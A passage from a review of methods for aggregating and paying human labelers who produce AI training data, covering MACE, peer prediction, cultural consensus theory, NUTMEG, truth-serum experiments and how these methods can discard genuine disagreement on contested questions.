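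The assumption works well when items have right answers. Hovy and colleagues tested MACE on three language tasks that experts had also labeled. The best version's competence scores correlated with labelers' actual accuracy at 0.90 or 0.91, compared with 0.73 to 0.81 for simple agreement with other labelers.

Another model, GLAD, also estimates how easy each item is. It sets the chance of a correct label at 1/(1 + e^(−αβ)), where α is the labeler's ability and β is the item's easiness. GLAD would tend to rate contested items as hard, so dissent on them would lower a labeler's ability score less. But it still treats one answer as true, so the Y-members would score lower than the X-members.

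### What happens when developers filter by agreement

Few datasets can be used to test whether such filters remove the right people, because researchers usually delete spammers' answers before publishing. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) considered 22 datasets and found two that kept these answers. One contains safety ratings of 350 items by 123 labelers, of whom 19 had failed quality checks. The other is a survey of 207 MTurk workers about their own work, with 40 known spammers. The researchers ranked people by MACE, by average agreement with others and by CrowdTruth, which measures agreement while allowing for ambiguous items. They then removed the lowest-ranked people, a few at a time.

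In the MTurk survey, no filter classified people more accurately than keeping everyone did. Removing a spammer adds one correct classification and removing a genuine respondent subtracts one, so at every cutoff at least half of the people removed were genuine. On the safety ratings, MACE and average agreement helped slightly, and worked best when they removed only 2–4% of labelers. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5%, because every filter moved the average rating away from that of the genuine labelers once it removed enough people.

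The filters were also designed to catch the wrong kind of spammer. Most spammers' answers resembled those of careful people, and the spammers who stood out tended to give nearly the same answer every time. Someone who always gives the most common answer agrees with others fairly often, so she can rank above a careful dissenter. A rise in agreement doesn't show that a filter is working, either. Hovy and colleagues point out that removing the person who agrees least always raises average agreement, even if this is repeated until only one labeler is left and agreement is trivially perfect.

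### Clustering labelers before paying them

*Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Users* (Agarwal, Mandal and colleagues, 2020) adapts a rule called correlated agreement to labelers who differ. The rule counts two answers as a match if they occur together more often than chance would predict. The original version counts the same pairs of answers as matches for everyone, but the new version can count different pairs for different people. For example, suppose one group of students grades essays accurately, a second gives only A's and E's, and a third reverses good and bad grades. An A from the second group might then match a B from the first or an E from the third.

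Estimating which answers go together for every pair of labelers would take too much data, because 100 labelers form 4,950 pairs. Agarwal and colleagues therefore sort labelers into clusters:

1. Compare how two labelers' answers relate to those of a third person who judged many of the same items. Put the two in the same cluster if the relationships are similar.
2. For each pair of clusters, estimate which answers should count as a match.
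3. Pay each labeler by the usual bonus and penalty, using the matches for her cluster and her partner's.

Five clusters require only 15 sets of estimates, one for each pair of clusters and one within each cluster. The number of labels needed grows in proportion to the number of labelers rather than to the square of that number.

In one of the paper's examples, four labelers form two pairs, and they tend to agree within each pair and disagree across pairs. Treating each pair as a cluster lets the rule reward opposite answers across the clusters. The disagreement is weaker between some labelers than others, so the cluster averages are slightly wrong for each individual, but they have the right sign and nobody loses pay.

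If every item in the 80/20 example is contested, this rule works perfectly. It matches an A from a Y-member with a B from an X-member, and every careful labeler earns 0.5. If 37.5% of items are uncontested, a Y-member earns 0.20 instead of 0. But once at least half the items are uncontested, clustering doesn't help her. X and Y then agree at least as often as they disagree across the batch, so the rule rewards the same matches as it would without clustering, and she earns exactly what the table shows.

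Agarwal and colleagues prove a limit on how much more a labeler can earn by being dishonest than by being honest. The limit is the sum of two errors, one from treating a cluster's members as identical and one from estimating how clusters relate. Answering without reading earns strictly less than honesty, provided honest pay exceeds that sum. The guarantee is approximate because, according to a 2015 proof by Radanovic and Faltings that the paper cites, no payment rule based only on answers can make honesty strictly best for labelers who differ, unless the developer knows how their opinions are distributed.

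The proof also assumes that a labeler bases her report only on her own opinion, so it doesn't cover a Y-member who recognizes contested items and gives X's answer on them. She would join X's cluster and, when 37.5% of items are uncontested, earn about 0.43 instead of 0.20.

The researchers tested the clustering on eight existing datasets, with tasks such as identifying dog breeds and judging whether websites suit children. When there were 15% as many clusters as labelers, which is still about one for every seven people, clustering error gave the average labeler an incentive to lie worth less than 20% of her expected pay. The researchers estimated each person's error rates using reference answers, which all eight datasets had. The results therefore show that the method can handle differences in skill and habit, but the experiments didn't test it on people with opposing values.

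Treating different kinds of item separately partly solves the problem with mixed batches. In *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks*, Mandal, Leifer and colleagues (2016) study items that differ in kind, such as whether a restaurant is noisy and whether it serves wine. In their example with three kinds of item, honest labelers lose about 0.08 per item under correlated agreement, while someone who always gives the same answer earns about 0.15. They correct this by determining which answers should count as a match separately for each kind of item. If a developer clustered labelers and also scored contested and uncontested items as separate batches, all careful labelers in the 80/20 example would earn 0.5, but the developer would already have to know which items are contested.

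### Methods for other kinds of group

Two related methods solve problems other than differences in values, though they may sound relevant to them. In *Truthful Information Elicitation from Hybrid Crowds*, Han, Ruan and colleagues (2021) consider people who have different forms of information about one true answer. For example, an expert may have a precise probability of rain tomorrow, while another person can say only that rain is likely. Their payment rules let each person choose a format and give them an incentive to report truthfully in it. This could help if some labelers can state how confident they are and others can't. The method depends on everyone's information being about the same truth, so it doesn't help when people want different things from a response.

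*Information Elicitation Meets Clustering* (Kong, 2021) groups items instead of labelers. It treats each item as a point whose coordinates are the shares of people who gave each answer, then looks for clusters that are both large and far apart. Suppose a batch contains equal numbers of four kinds of item, which receive 100%, 80%, 20% and 0% of votes for A. If 40% of labelers start clicking A on everything, the shares become 100%, 88%, 52% and 40%. A majority vote now chooses A on the third kind of item, but the clustering still groups it with the fourth. With two possible answers, the method amounts to the surprisingly popular rule, except that it uses the average share across items instead of people's predictions.

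The developer needs some outside information, such as a few known answers, to decide which cluster means A. Each contested item in the 80/20 example then gets X's answer. The method protects the result from careless clicking, but it discards Y's opinions, as a majority vote does.

### Looking for more than one culture

Anthropologists have a similar problem when they ask people about local beliefs without an answer key. In 1986, Romney, Weller and Batchelder proposed a solution called cultural consensus theory. It estimates each person's knowledge of the culture from how often they agree with others, then gives more weight to the answers of those who know more. The original version assumes that there is a single set of culturally correct answers, that people answer independently, and that the questions cover one topic at one level of difficulty.

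Unlike Dawid and Skene's model, the theory includes a check on its main assumption. The researcher calculates the correlation between each pair of people's answers, then uses factor analysis to look for a few underlying patterns that could explain the correlations. If there is one culture, the first pattern should be much stronger than the second and positively related to everyone's answers. A common rule of thumb requires the first to be at least three times as strong as the second, and more recent work suggests five times.

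The check catches sharp divisions but can miss milder ones. If all items in the 80/20 example are contested, Y-members correlate negatively with the main pattern, which reveals the second group. If only 20% are contested, the correlation between an X-member and a Y-member is 0.6. The first pattern is then about 7.6 times as strong as the second, and everyone correlates positively with it, so the data pass both parts of the check. Y-members score about 0.70 and X-members 0.99, so Y-members appear to know less about the culture. A developer could avoid this by running the check only on items that split the vote.

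Later versions of the theory allow for several cultures, each with its own set of answers, and estimate which one each person belongs to. This is close to what a developer needs, because nobody has to name the groups in advance. But the labelers must all answer the same series of questions, and the theory's usual guideline is at least 29 people per group when they have only moderate knowledge. If a group makes up 20% of the pool, the developer would need about 145 labelers to include 29 of its members.

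### NUTMEG: estimating spam and group opinion together

Ivey's NUTMEG model differs from MACE only in assuming that each item has one true label per group, rather than one for everyone. A labeler who tries gives her own group's label, while one who spams chooses labels by her own habit, as in MACE. The developer must specify each labeler's group, and the model then estimates every group's labels and every labeler's competence together.

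Suppose each labeler tries 90% of the time and otherwise picks one of two answers at random. She then gives her group's label 95% of the time. If three X-members choose A and two Y-members choose B, the odds that Y's label is B rather than A are 19 × 19 = 361 to 1. MACE would pool all five votes and treat B as wrong for everyone. With only one Y-member, the odds fall to 19 to 1, so a single mistake could be taken for the whole group's label.

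Ivey first tested NUTMEG on simulated data with 150 labelers, split 80/20 between two groups, and 500 items with five labels each. The share of items on which the groups differed ranged from 0 to 100%, and average spam from 0 to 25%. As the groups differed on more items, majority voting, Dawid and Skene's model, MACE and two other methods still recovered the majority's labels well but became less accurate at recovering the minority's. NUTMEG recovered both, though raising spam from 0 to 25% lowered its accuracy for the minority by about 4% on average. Its competence scores had an average correlation of 0.81 with labelers' real competence, compared with 0.58 for MACE.

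NUTMEG didn't measure the amount of disagreement as reliably. It overestimated disagreement between the groups when there was little and underestimated it when there was a lot. A developer could therefore find apparent value differences in a pool that has none. This is partly because most items have few minority labels. With five random labelers per item and a 20% minority, 33% of items have no label from the minority and another 41% have exactly one. When nobody from a group labeled an item, NUTMEG can only guess the group's label from other items on which the remaining groups gave similar answers.

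A second simulation varied the size of the minority, with 10% spam and disagreement on 20% of items. When the minority made up 30% of labelers, five labels per item were enough to recover 92% of its labels. Copying the majority's labels would have recovered nearly 80%, because the groups agreed on 80% of items. When the minority made up 10% of labelers, even 15 labels per item were too few to reach 92%. Ivey recommends making sure that each group labels enough items, which is more efficient than collecting more labels from everyone.

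These simulations favor NUTMEG because they follow its assumptions that everyone in a group has the same opinion and that each labeler's group is known. Ivey therefore tested NUTMEG on POPQUORN, a dataset of politeness and offensiveness ratings that records labelers' gender, age, race and education. Ivey used NUTMEG to clean the labels, trained a language model on them to predict each group's ratings, and compared its predictions with ratings from people who weren't in the training data.

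The NUTMEG model predicted the spread of politeness ratings better than models trained on majority votes, MACE's labels or everyone's raw labels. On offensiveness, the models didn't differ significantly. Some of the NUTMEG model's advantage on politeness may come simply from making a separate prediction for each group, since the models trained on majority votes and MACE's labels made one prediction for everybody.

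### Whether the groups are value groups

Ivey attributes the offensiveness result to a lack of systematic differences in ratings between demographic groups. Ivey read the data and found that most examples were highly subjective. For instance, some people may find an encouraging message offensive because it contains vulgar language. People of the same age or gender can easily disagree about that.

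Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, measured how much demographics help predict individual ratings of offensive comments. On a scale from 0 to 4, a model given only the text was off by 0.88 points on average. Adding the person's demographics reduced the error to 0.79. Replacing demographics with answers to a short survey about the person's experiences and opinions of online content, which is less intrusive, also gave an error of 0.79. Using both reduced it to 0.69.

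NUTMEG can still mistake genuine disagreement for spam if the developer groups labelers by a trait that poorly predicts their values. Suppose the developer divides the 80/20 pool by age, and 30% of the older half and 10% of the younger half belong to Y. X-members are the majority in both halves, so the model will usually give both halves X's labels and again treat the Y-members as spammers. Because each age group has its own labels, people could think the developer had accounted for differences in values, even though Y's view is missing from both sets.

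Clustering labelers by their answers avoids this mistake but needs a lot of overlap between labelers. Suppose everyone in the 80/20 pool slips on 10% of items and only 20% of items are contested. Two X-members agree 82% of the time, and an X-member and a Y-member agree 69% of the time. To tell whether two people belong to the same group, with a 5% chance of error each way, the developer needs about 120 items that both have labeled. In Ivey's first simulation, two labelers had less than one item in common on average. If the developer asks both people only about contested items, five are enough. A short set of divisive items that every labeler answers would therefore identify the groups with far fewer labels than ordinary labeling requires.

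Labelers in a clear cluster may share a misunderstanding rather than a value. *Permutation-Invariant Consensus over Crowdsourced Labels* presents a model for labelers who systematically confuse what the categories mean. One example is labelers who think they are supposed to pick the worse response. They are careful, consistent and in agreement with one another, so Agarwal and colleagues' rule would put them in a cluster and pay them in full. NUTMEG would report their reversed labels as the group's opinion if the developer had listed them as a group.

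The developer can detect this mistake with uncontested items, since people who have misread the form reverse their labels on those too, while Y-members agree with everyone else. A shared false belief is harder to find because it affects only the items that depend on it. Labelers who think vegetables supply plenty of vitamin B12 would agree with other people about cocktail recipes but disagree with them about vegan diets, as a group with different values about food might. The developer would again have to ask about the fact separately to tell the two apart.

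## What happened when people were paid by these rules

The theorems behind the truth serum and peer prediction describe what people would do if they understood the payments and expected others to be honest. In experiments with real money, these payments have made some participants more honest and others less. The effect seems to depend heavily on what researchers told participants. Most studies of the truth serum didn't explain the scoring and told participants only that they would earn the most by being honest. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025), a review of more than 25 payment rules, calls this the "intimidation method". This promise could make people more honest even if nobody calculated a score, so an experiment that relies on it can't show whether the rule itself encourages honesty.

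### A game in which lying paid better

In *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014), 1,988 MTurk workers played a game about Halloween candy. One type of house gave out 20% M&M's and 80% gummy bears, and the other 70% M&M's and 30% gummy bears. Players knew these figures but not which type of house they were visiting. In each round, every player secretly received one candy and told a clown which kind it was. The clown compared the players' claims to decide their payments. Each worker earned $1 plus the average of their payments over 20 or 30 rounds.

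Under the first payment rule, two players who claimed M&M's earned $1.50 each, two who claimed gummy bears earned $1.20 each, and players whose claims differed earned 10 or 30 cents. If the others are honest, a player with M&M's expects 92 cents for saying so and 67 cents for lying, so honesty is an equilibrium. But if all players always claim M&M's, they each earn $1.50 every round. The researchers also tried three other rules, two of which made it less attractive for everyone to give the same answer.

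| Payment rule | Players | Pay if all are honest | Pay if all claim the same candy | Result by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching on M&M's pays most | 3 | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | All claimed M&M's in 46% of games |
| Any match pays the same | 3 | $0.98 | $1.50 | All claimed gummy bears in 36% of games |
| Identical claims are not an equilibrium | 4 | $0.90 | $0.80 | No game was fully honest |
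| Identical claims pay very little | 4 | $0.50 | $0.15 | No game was fully honest |
| Flat pay | 1 | $0.90 | $0.90 | Two thirds of players were honest throughout |

Only 15–20% of players were honest throughout under the first, third and fourth rules. Making identical claims less profitable mostly stopped players from coordinating on them, but it didn't make players honest. Under the fourth rule, players averaged 57 cents a round, more than the 50 cents they would have earned if everyone had been honest. No game was fully honest, but this adds little to the individual figures, because if 20% of players are honest, a random group of four will be entirely honest only about once in 600 games.

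Gao and colleagues point out that honesty took no effort in their game, because players only had to repeat what they had seen. Flat pay might do worse when an honest answer takes work. Players also stayed with the same partners and saw a summary of the others' claims after each round, which made coordination much easier than it would be for labelers working separately. The players on flat pay played alone, so the groups differed in whether they had partners as well as in how they were paid.

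Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, add that the experimenters told players how they would be paid but not that honesty was an equilibrium. Someone running a real survey would want to encourage honest answers. The objection is reasonable, but it implies that the payments may work only if people are also told that honesty is an equilibrium.

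### Claims to recognize invented names

In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, Weaver and Prelec (2013) used a task in which they could catch some false answers. Participants said whether they recognized each of a series of names and terms, such as politicians, films and scientific words. In most versions, they also predicted what share of other people would recognize each one. A third of the items were made up, so anyone who claimed to recognize one of those was exaggerating, being careless or confusing it with something real.

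The first experiment had 133 participants in university laboratories. The researchers paid $25 to the third of participants with the highest truth serum scores or, in the comparison groups, to a third chosen at random. The second experiment had 117 students working online, who earned either $1.50 per point of information score or a flat 25 cents per item, and saw their payment after each item. In both experiments, some participants also earned a bonus of 10 or 25 cents for every item they claimed to recognize, which gave them a reason to lie. Participants paid by the truth serum read that the method rewards honesty and that an MIT professor had published it in *Science*.

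| Payment | Invented items claimed, first experiment | Invented items claimed, second experiment | Real items claimed, first experiment | Real items claimed, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No truth serum | 20% | 24% | 58% | 58% |
| No truth serum, bonus for claiming | 42% | 55% | 71% | 77% |
| Truth serum | 14% | 13% | 57% | 54% |
| Truth serum, bonus for claiming | 14% | 16% | 57% | 56% |

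The truth serum almost canceled the effect of the bonus. The truth serum had a smaller effect when participants had no financial reason to exaggerate, which is the usual situation for labelers. In the first experiment, participants paid according to the truth serum spent 14% longer on the questionnaire, so some of the improvement probably came from greater care. The payments may also have made people too cautious. In the second experiment, claims to recognize Vicente Fox, a real former president of Mexico, fell by 19 percentage points. Some people may have stopped exaggerating, but others may have no longer counted a vague memory as recognition.

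In another experiment, all 70 participants could earn 15 cents for each item they claimed to recognize. People who had signed an oath to tell the truth claimed 52% of the invented items, while people paid by the truth serum claimed 21%.

Total scores also helped to identify unreliable participants. Among those in the second experiment who were paid only by the truth serum, a person's total score correlated at −0.60 with the share of invented items they claimed to know. Three people scored far below everyone else. One of them claimed to know an obscure rum but not Jim Beam, a best-selling whiskey. Weaver and Prelec reasonably doubt this answer, but a labeler with unusual tastes could express equally odd preferences without making any mistakes.

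The scores rewarded honesty only where most people were already fairly honest. In the first experiment, among participants paid only by the truth serum, claiming an invented item scored −0.99 on average and denying it +0.34. Weaver and Prelec also calculated scores for participants paid only the bonus for claiming items. In that group, claiming an invented item scored +0.23 and denying it +0.08, so paying them by the truth serum would have rewarded exaggeration.

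### Votes on giving money away

Weaver and Prelec also asked people to vote on whether every participant should donate $4 to the National Endowment for the Arts, a US government agency that funds arts projects. In a binding vote, 44% were in favor, compared with 76% in a hypothetical vote. When the researchers promised to reward honesty in the hypothetical vote, support was 47%, or 50% among people who had first practiced on the recognition task. The promise removed most of the exaggeration, but the four groups had only 114 people combined, so the experiment could easily have missed a remaining exaggeration of 20 points.

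The scores can't explain the fall in support. Among participants without practice, a vote in favor scored +0.35 and a vote against scored −0.10, so people who resisted the temptation to exaggerate earned less. Participants also voted only once, so they couldn't learn from their scores. The fall must have come from the promise or from having to predict other people's votes.

Barrage and Lee ran a similar experiment with students in 2010. According to Lehmann, 40% voted to donate when the money was real and 81% when it wasn't, averaged over two public goods. The truth serum and the promise lowered the 81% to 66%, removing only a little more than a third of the exaggeration. Warning students that people tend to exaggerate in hypothetical votes worked equally well. The promise affected only women and people new to such studies, which is a concern for developers who employ the same labelers for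 months.

### Coin flips, default answers and judgments of content

Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017), in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, asked people to report coin flips and dice rolls. Nobody could check any individual report, but the researchers knew what honest reports should look like on average. As Lehmann describes the design, participants earned extra for reporting heads or high numbers. Some also read that researchers at MIT had helped to develop an algorithm for detecting honesty, and that the top third of scorers would receive 50 cents. Those who read this message exaggerated less. Showing people their scores after each report had little further effect.

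The truth serum gives people no incentive to report a coin flip honestly, because one person's flip is not evidence about anyone else's. Suppose 55% of people report heads and the average prediction is 50%. Reporting heads scores ln(0.55/0.50) = +0.10 and reporting tails scores ln(0.45/0.50) = −0.11, whichever side the coin landed on. So the promise can explain the improvement, but the incentives in the theorem can't. Frank and colleagues also found that the treatment changed answers to a pricing survey, but there they had no known distribution of honest answers for comparison.

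Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic (2022) used ordinary survey questions about health, well-being and knowledge of languages. Lehmann reports that people paid by the truth serum, who also received the promise, gave much the same answers as people paid a flat fee. A second version had one answer already selected, and more people chose it, though this effect was slightly weaker among those paid by the truth serum. Accepting a preselected answer resembles clicking the first response on a labeling form, so this is modest evidence that the method can reduce low-effort answers.

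Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011), in *Designing incentives for inexpert raters*, studied a task closer to labeling. They tested social and financial incentives on workers from an online labor market who analyzed written or visual material. The workers did better than chance overall, but their results varied considerably with the task's difficulty. One financial incentive came with a description of the truth serum. Lehmann reports that workers who received the promise were significantly more accurate than workers paid by a proper scoring rule. This supports using the promise, but again not the scoring rule behind it.

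### Testing the rule without the promise

In Weaver and Prelec's third experiment, 27 participants took the recognition test without being asked to be honest or given any explanation of the payments. After each item, they saw what they had earned. They claimed to recognize 19% of the invented items overall, and made fewer such claims as the test went on. In the last quarter, they claimed to recognize fewer invented items than either the flat-pay group or the truth serum group in the second experiment, although only the difference from the flat-pay group was statistically significant.

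This suggests that people can learn from the scores alone, but the experiment made learning easier than it would be in practice. The payment for each answer was based on the earlier truth serum group, whose members had received the promise, so it stayed the same however the new participants answered. Under these fixed payments, invented names lost money. If new labelers were scored against one another from the start, early exaggeration could make further exaggeration profitable.

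The strongest test of a rule on its own was of peer betting, a method by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025). It builds on an earlier method in which people bet on how many others will say yes. For example, a ticket that costs 35 cents might pay 60 cents if 60% of people say yes. A person's own opinion is evidence about what others think, so those who would say yes have more reason to buy.

As Lehmann describes the experiment, participants had to identify the correct one of two boxes of marbles. Before answering, they could do extra, unpaid work to draw a marble from that box. The researchers fully explained the payments and gave no hint that honesty was best. People who bet on one another's answers did more extra work than people on flat pay, but less than people who bet on the correct answer. Those who did more work were also more accurate. Unlike in the candy game, a good answer took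 effort in this experiment, and the peer-based payments helped.

In a second study, peer betting increased admissions of breaking infectious-disease safety rules by 10%, which suggests it overcame some embarrassment, but participants reported understanding the task less well. A separate study of the very similar earlier method found no improvement over flat pay.

Other trials have tested the peer truth serum (Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic, 2017, *Peer Truth Serum*). It pays people for matching another person's answer, and pays more if that answer has been rare so far. Suppose 10% of past answers were B, 90% were A, and a match pays 1 divided by the answer's past share. A match on B then pays 10, and a match on A pays 1.11. Someone who prefers B and thinks 20% of others do too expects 2 for saying B and 0.89 for saying A.

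- *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* (2014) reports that this payment corrected biases that crowd workers shared, and raised accuracy by up to 80%.
- Lehmann describes two later trials, one on students grading each other's work and one on self-reports from online workers. Both explained the basic features of the rule and found slight but significant improvements, though it isn't clear how well participants understood it.
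- Garcin and Faltings (2014), in *Swissnoise*, ran online polls and found that peer prediction could perform about as well as prediction markets, in which people trade bets on an outcome.

Explaining the payments doesn't always help. *Belief Elicitation* tested a different rule, which pays for probability estimates and should reward honesty whatever other people do. The participants knew the correct probability, but when the researchers clearly explained the payments, more than 40% of reports were false, and only 15% of participants consistently told the truth.

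Lehmann concludes that the promise works reliably, but that the evidence for the rules themselves is sparse and weak, and that researchers and businesses shouldn't adopt them yet. Most rules are too complicated for participants to understand, and people can't respond to incentives they don't understand. Many studies also replaced the payments in the theorem with a prize for the top scorers. A contest rewards people for taking risks, whereas the theorem assumes that they maximize their average score. Lehmann argues that new rules should be simpler and that researchers should compare them with flat pay, which often works well.

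The evidence for the promise is also less consistent than Lehmann's conclusion suggests. The promise removed most of the exaggeration in one donation experiment and about a third in another, but made no difference to ordinary survey answers. It worked most clearly when participants had a reason to lie, such as a bonus for claiming to recognize more names.

### Whether the promise is deceptive

Weaver and Prelec told participants that people who tell the truth "score higher overall". Lehmann considers such promises potentially deceptive, because honesty earns the most on average only if other people are honest and the theorem's assumptions hold, and researchers can't guarantee either in advance. Participants who discover this may stop trusting researchers' instructions. Lehmann compares the promise to an old psychological technique of connecting people to a fake lie detector.

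Weaver and Prelec call the fake lie detector ethically objectionable. They didn't explain their own scoring formula to participants, and they warn that a full explanation could confuse people or encourage them to game the system. In their recognition experiments, the promise was broadly accurate, since false claims lost money, but perhaps only because participants believed it. When people exaggerated freely, the same formula gave higher scores to false claims.

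The promise is harder to defend when researchers expect people to lie. In 2012, John, Loewenstein and Prelec asked psychologists whether they had used questionable research practices, and told some of them that the truth serum would reward truthful answers. Admissions were slightly higher in that group. The survey also asked what share of psychologists who had used each practice would admit it. Lehmann argues that the researchers were therefore assuming some dishonesty, so the theorem no longer applied, and that they should have told participants so.

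Frank and colleagues described the score as an algorithm for detecting honesty. This is more misleading than saying that honest people tend to score higher, because the score doesn't show whether any one answer is honest. A developer could instead tell labelers, "If the other labelers answer honestly, you can expect to earn the most by answering honestly too." This is accurate when the theorem's assumptions hold, but it may persuade fewer people.

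### Questions with no right answer

Most of these experiments either used tasks with a known answer, such as a candy, an invented name or the correct box, or compared what people said with what they did when money was at stake. Researchers can measure honesty and effort this way, but they can't tell whether the payments remove mistakes while preserving genuine disagreement, because a minority answer about an invented name is wrong.

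The recognition test does show that sincere mistakes can persist under these payments. In the second experiment, 43% of people paid by the truth serum claimed to recognize *Sister Act 3: Soul Remedy*, a film that doesn't exist, and 54% claimed to recognize the invented grammatical term "interjunction", about the same shares as among people on flat pay. Weaver and Prelec think that many people confused these items with the real *Sister Act* films and the word "interjection". The payments reduced careless or exaggerated claims on most other invented items, but not the claims that people apparently believed. They would probably also not change the answer of a labeler who sincerely believes that vegetables supply plenty of vitamin B12.

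A few experiments did cover opinions and preferences. In a 2023 study that Lehmann reviews, Schoenegger asked people recruited through Prolific seven philosophical questions. The truth serum and the promise significantly changed the answers to four of them. Schoenegger and Verheyen found no effect in a follow-up with different questions. Even the first result is hard to interpret, because the people who changed their answers may have thought more carefully, or they may have guessed which answers would score well.

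Zawojska and Krawczyk (2022) used choice matching to ask people in Warsaw how much they would pay for new solar panels in the city. Participants also decided how much of 1,000 zloty to give to reforestation, and the final donation depended partly on the choices of people who had named a similar price for the panels. This gives people a reason to be honest if they expect those who value solar panels more to give more to reforestation. Lehmann reports that only 54% of people expected this, while up to 25% expected the opposite. Participants named higher prices than an unpaid comparison group and said they understood the survey less well. Nobody knows what they would really have paid, so it is unclear whether their answers were more or less honest than the comparison group's.

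The same problem would arise if a developer paid labelers by one of these rules and the share of minority labels fell. Labelers might be making fewer slips, or more of them might be hiding their dissent. To tell which, the developer could randomly assign labelers to the new payment or flat pay, then ask all of them to review their own labels with no reward for agreeing with others. If the payment worked as intended, labelers would withdraw fewer labels, and the number of minority labels they stood by would not fall. Lehmann's review describes no experiment of this kind.

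## How the methods fail on contested questions

On contested questions, the methods can fail even when every labeler answers honestly. A developer may then discard genuine disagreement or keep mistakes.

### People misjudge one another's opinions

The truth serum and the surprisingly popular rule compare answers with predictions, so errors in people's predictions shift the results even when nobody's opinion has changed. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) measured how large these errors can be in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*. They asked 327 researchers in natural language processing (NLP) whether they agreed with statements about their field and what share of their colleagues would agree. The last two columns show what each answer would have scored under the truth serum. These scores are approximate because the survey collected predictions in bands 20 points wide.

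| Statement | Agreed | Predicted to agree | Score for agreeing | Score for disagreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing methods will solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% | −1.02 | +0.45 |
| Text-only tests can measure language understanding | 36% | 47% | −0.27 | +0.19 |
| Language models can understand language | 51% | 49% | +0.04 | −0.04 |
| Anonymous review justifies limits on sharing papers early | 63% | 51% | +0.21 | −0.28 |
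| Most NLP research has dubious scientific value | 67% | 48% | +0.33 | −0.45 |

The less common answer scores below zero in every row. People's predictions were closer to 50% than the real shares, so they overestimated the minority's share each time. A developer who filtered labelers by score would penalize the 17% who believe in scaling, although nothing suggests that they were careless.

Predictions were accurate where researchers already knew that the field was divided, as on whether language models understand language. Keeping only the confident predictors wouldn't have corrected the other predictions, since those who felt completely confident were off by 20.9 points on average, compared with 18.5 for those who felt slightly confident. Only about 5% of eligible researchers took part, and many found the survey through Twitter, so some of the gap between predicted and actual views may come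 from who responded.

Psychologists call a widely shared misperception of this kind pluralistic ignorance. It can arise when people keep quiet about views they think are unpopular, or when a loud minority seems larger than it is. *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* (Sparkman, Geiger and Weber, 2022) found it in a sample of 6,119 people. Actual support was 66–80%, depending on the policy, but the average estimate was only 37–43%. If 73% of people support a policy and predicted support is 40%, a supporter would score +0.60 and an opponent −0.80.

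The error can also favor a view that is more common than people think. The NLP researchers underestimated by 12 to 19 points how many colleagues thought that some important problems would require explicit linguistic structure. Among women, 65% thought so, compared with 42% of men, and the predictions were closer to the men's answers. The truth serum would have rewarded this view, which women held more often.

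The direction of the error also varies by country. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* reports that people in seven countries underestimated the share of their compatriots who see climate change as mainly human-caused, while people in four others overestimated it, by 17 points in China. Bursztyn, Cappelen and colleagues, in *How are Gender Norms Perceived?*, found misperceptions about women working outside the home and about affirmative action across 60 countries, and these also differed by context. A developer therefore can't apply the same correction everywhere.

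False consensus, the tendency to see one's own choice as common, is less of a problem than it sounds. McCoy and Prelec describe a study in which about half of students said they would wear a sign reading "Repent" around campus. Those students predicted that 61% of others would wear it, while students who refused predicted 30%. The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that such a gap can be rational, because a person's own choice is evidence about other people. Someone who considered every share from 0 to 100% equally likely would predict 67% after deciding to wear the sign and 33% after deciding not to. The truth serum relies on this gap. The two groups' predictions also averaged about 46%, close to the true figure, so misperception would not have helped either answer much.

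Exaggerating the other side's views does more harm. *Misperceptions about Others* (Bursztyn and Yang, 2021), a review of field studies, found that misperceptions were much larger about members of other groups. The published version covers 434 measured perceptions and over a million observations. If labelers think the other camp is more extreme than it is, they will predict too many votes for "B much better", and people who sincerely choose that answer will score badly.

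If labelers' predictions were unbiased, their errors would average out over many items. When their errors on one topic keep going in the same direction, they probably misjudge opinion on it. The developer can then tell them how people answered earlier items. Bursztyn and Yang found that such corrections generally work. But the developer has to collect those answers first, and labelers who learn what the majority thinks may start to follow it.

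The truth serum's incentives depend on what a labeler believes, even if she is wrong. A researcher who thinks that half of her colleagues believe in scaling, and that others underestimate that share, still expects to earn the most by answering honestly. This is a good reason to base her pay on the scores, at least until she sees them, but it doesn't justify using the scores to decide whose labels to keep.

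### Labelers start from different beliefs

Suppose a researcher who believes in scaling has read the survey. She expects 17% of her colleagues to agree with her and knows they will predict 47% agreement. She therefore expects a score of −1.02 for answering honestly and +0.45 for lying. The theorem no longer applies because she and her colleagues don't have a common prior.

McCoy and Prelec's model makes the demanding assumption that labelers share a prior and know that the others share it. Lehmann notes that if this were true, a developer would need a prediction from only one labeler, because her answer and prediction together would reveal the prior. Lehmann adds that the truth serum makes it easy to check whether labelers share a prior, but no study has reported doing so. Public datasets from related research show that people often start from very different beliefs.

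A developer can check this by comparing the predictions of people who gave the same answer. In the running example, everyone who answered B should predict 34%. If some predict 30% and others 60%, the difference may be noise, since people are bad at estimating percentages. But if labelers from one country consistently predict higher percentages than the others across many items, they probably start from different beliefs.

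This failure mostly leads developers to discard dissent. A labeler who lives where B is popular may predict 60% support for B because that is what she sees around her. A developer who trusts the labelers with the most accurate predictions will give her labels less weight, however carefully she read the responses.

Some rules work without a common prior, but they have drawbacks. Lehmann describes a version of the peer truth serum that needs several questions per labeler, and a set of bets by Baillon and Xu that handles only yes-or-no answers and is harder to explain. A developer could also score labelers only against others from similar backgrounds, but every item would then need enough labelers from each background.

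### Labelers who care what the model learns

The theorems assume that people care only about their pay. Lehmann distinguishes this case from one in which an adviser also cares about the decision, as political advisers usually do, and says the second case needs different rules. Labelers can easily be in the adviser's position. For example, a labeler may find response A more helpful but want the model to repeat the political message in response B.

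In the truth serum example, a labeler who believes A loses an average of 0.35 points by answering B. If each point is worth $1, a labeler who would pay more than 35 cents to push the model toward B will lie. Doing this on 1,000 items would cost $350, which an organized campaign could easily afford. The developer then keeps the false answers as genuine disagreement, and can't detect them from the scores if enough labelers lie in the same way.

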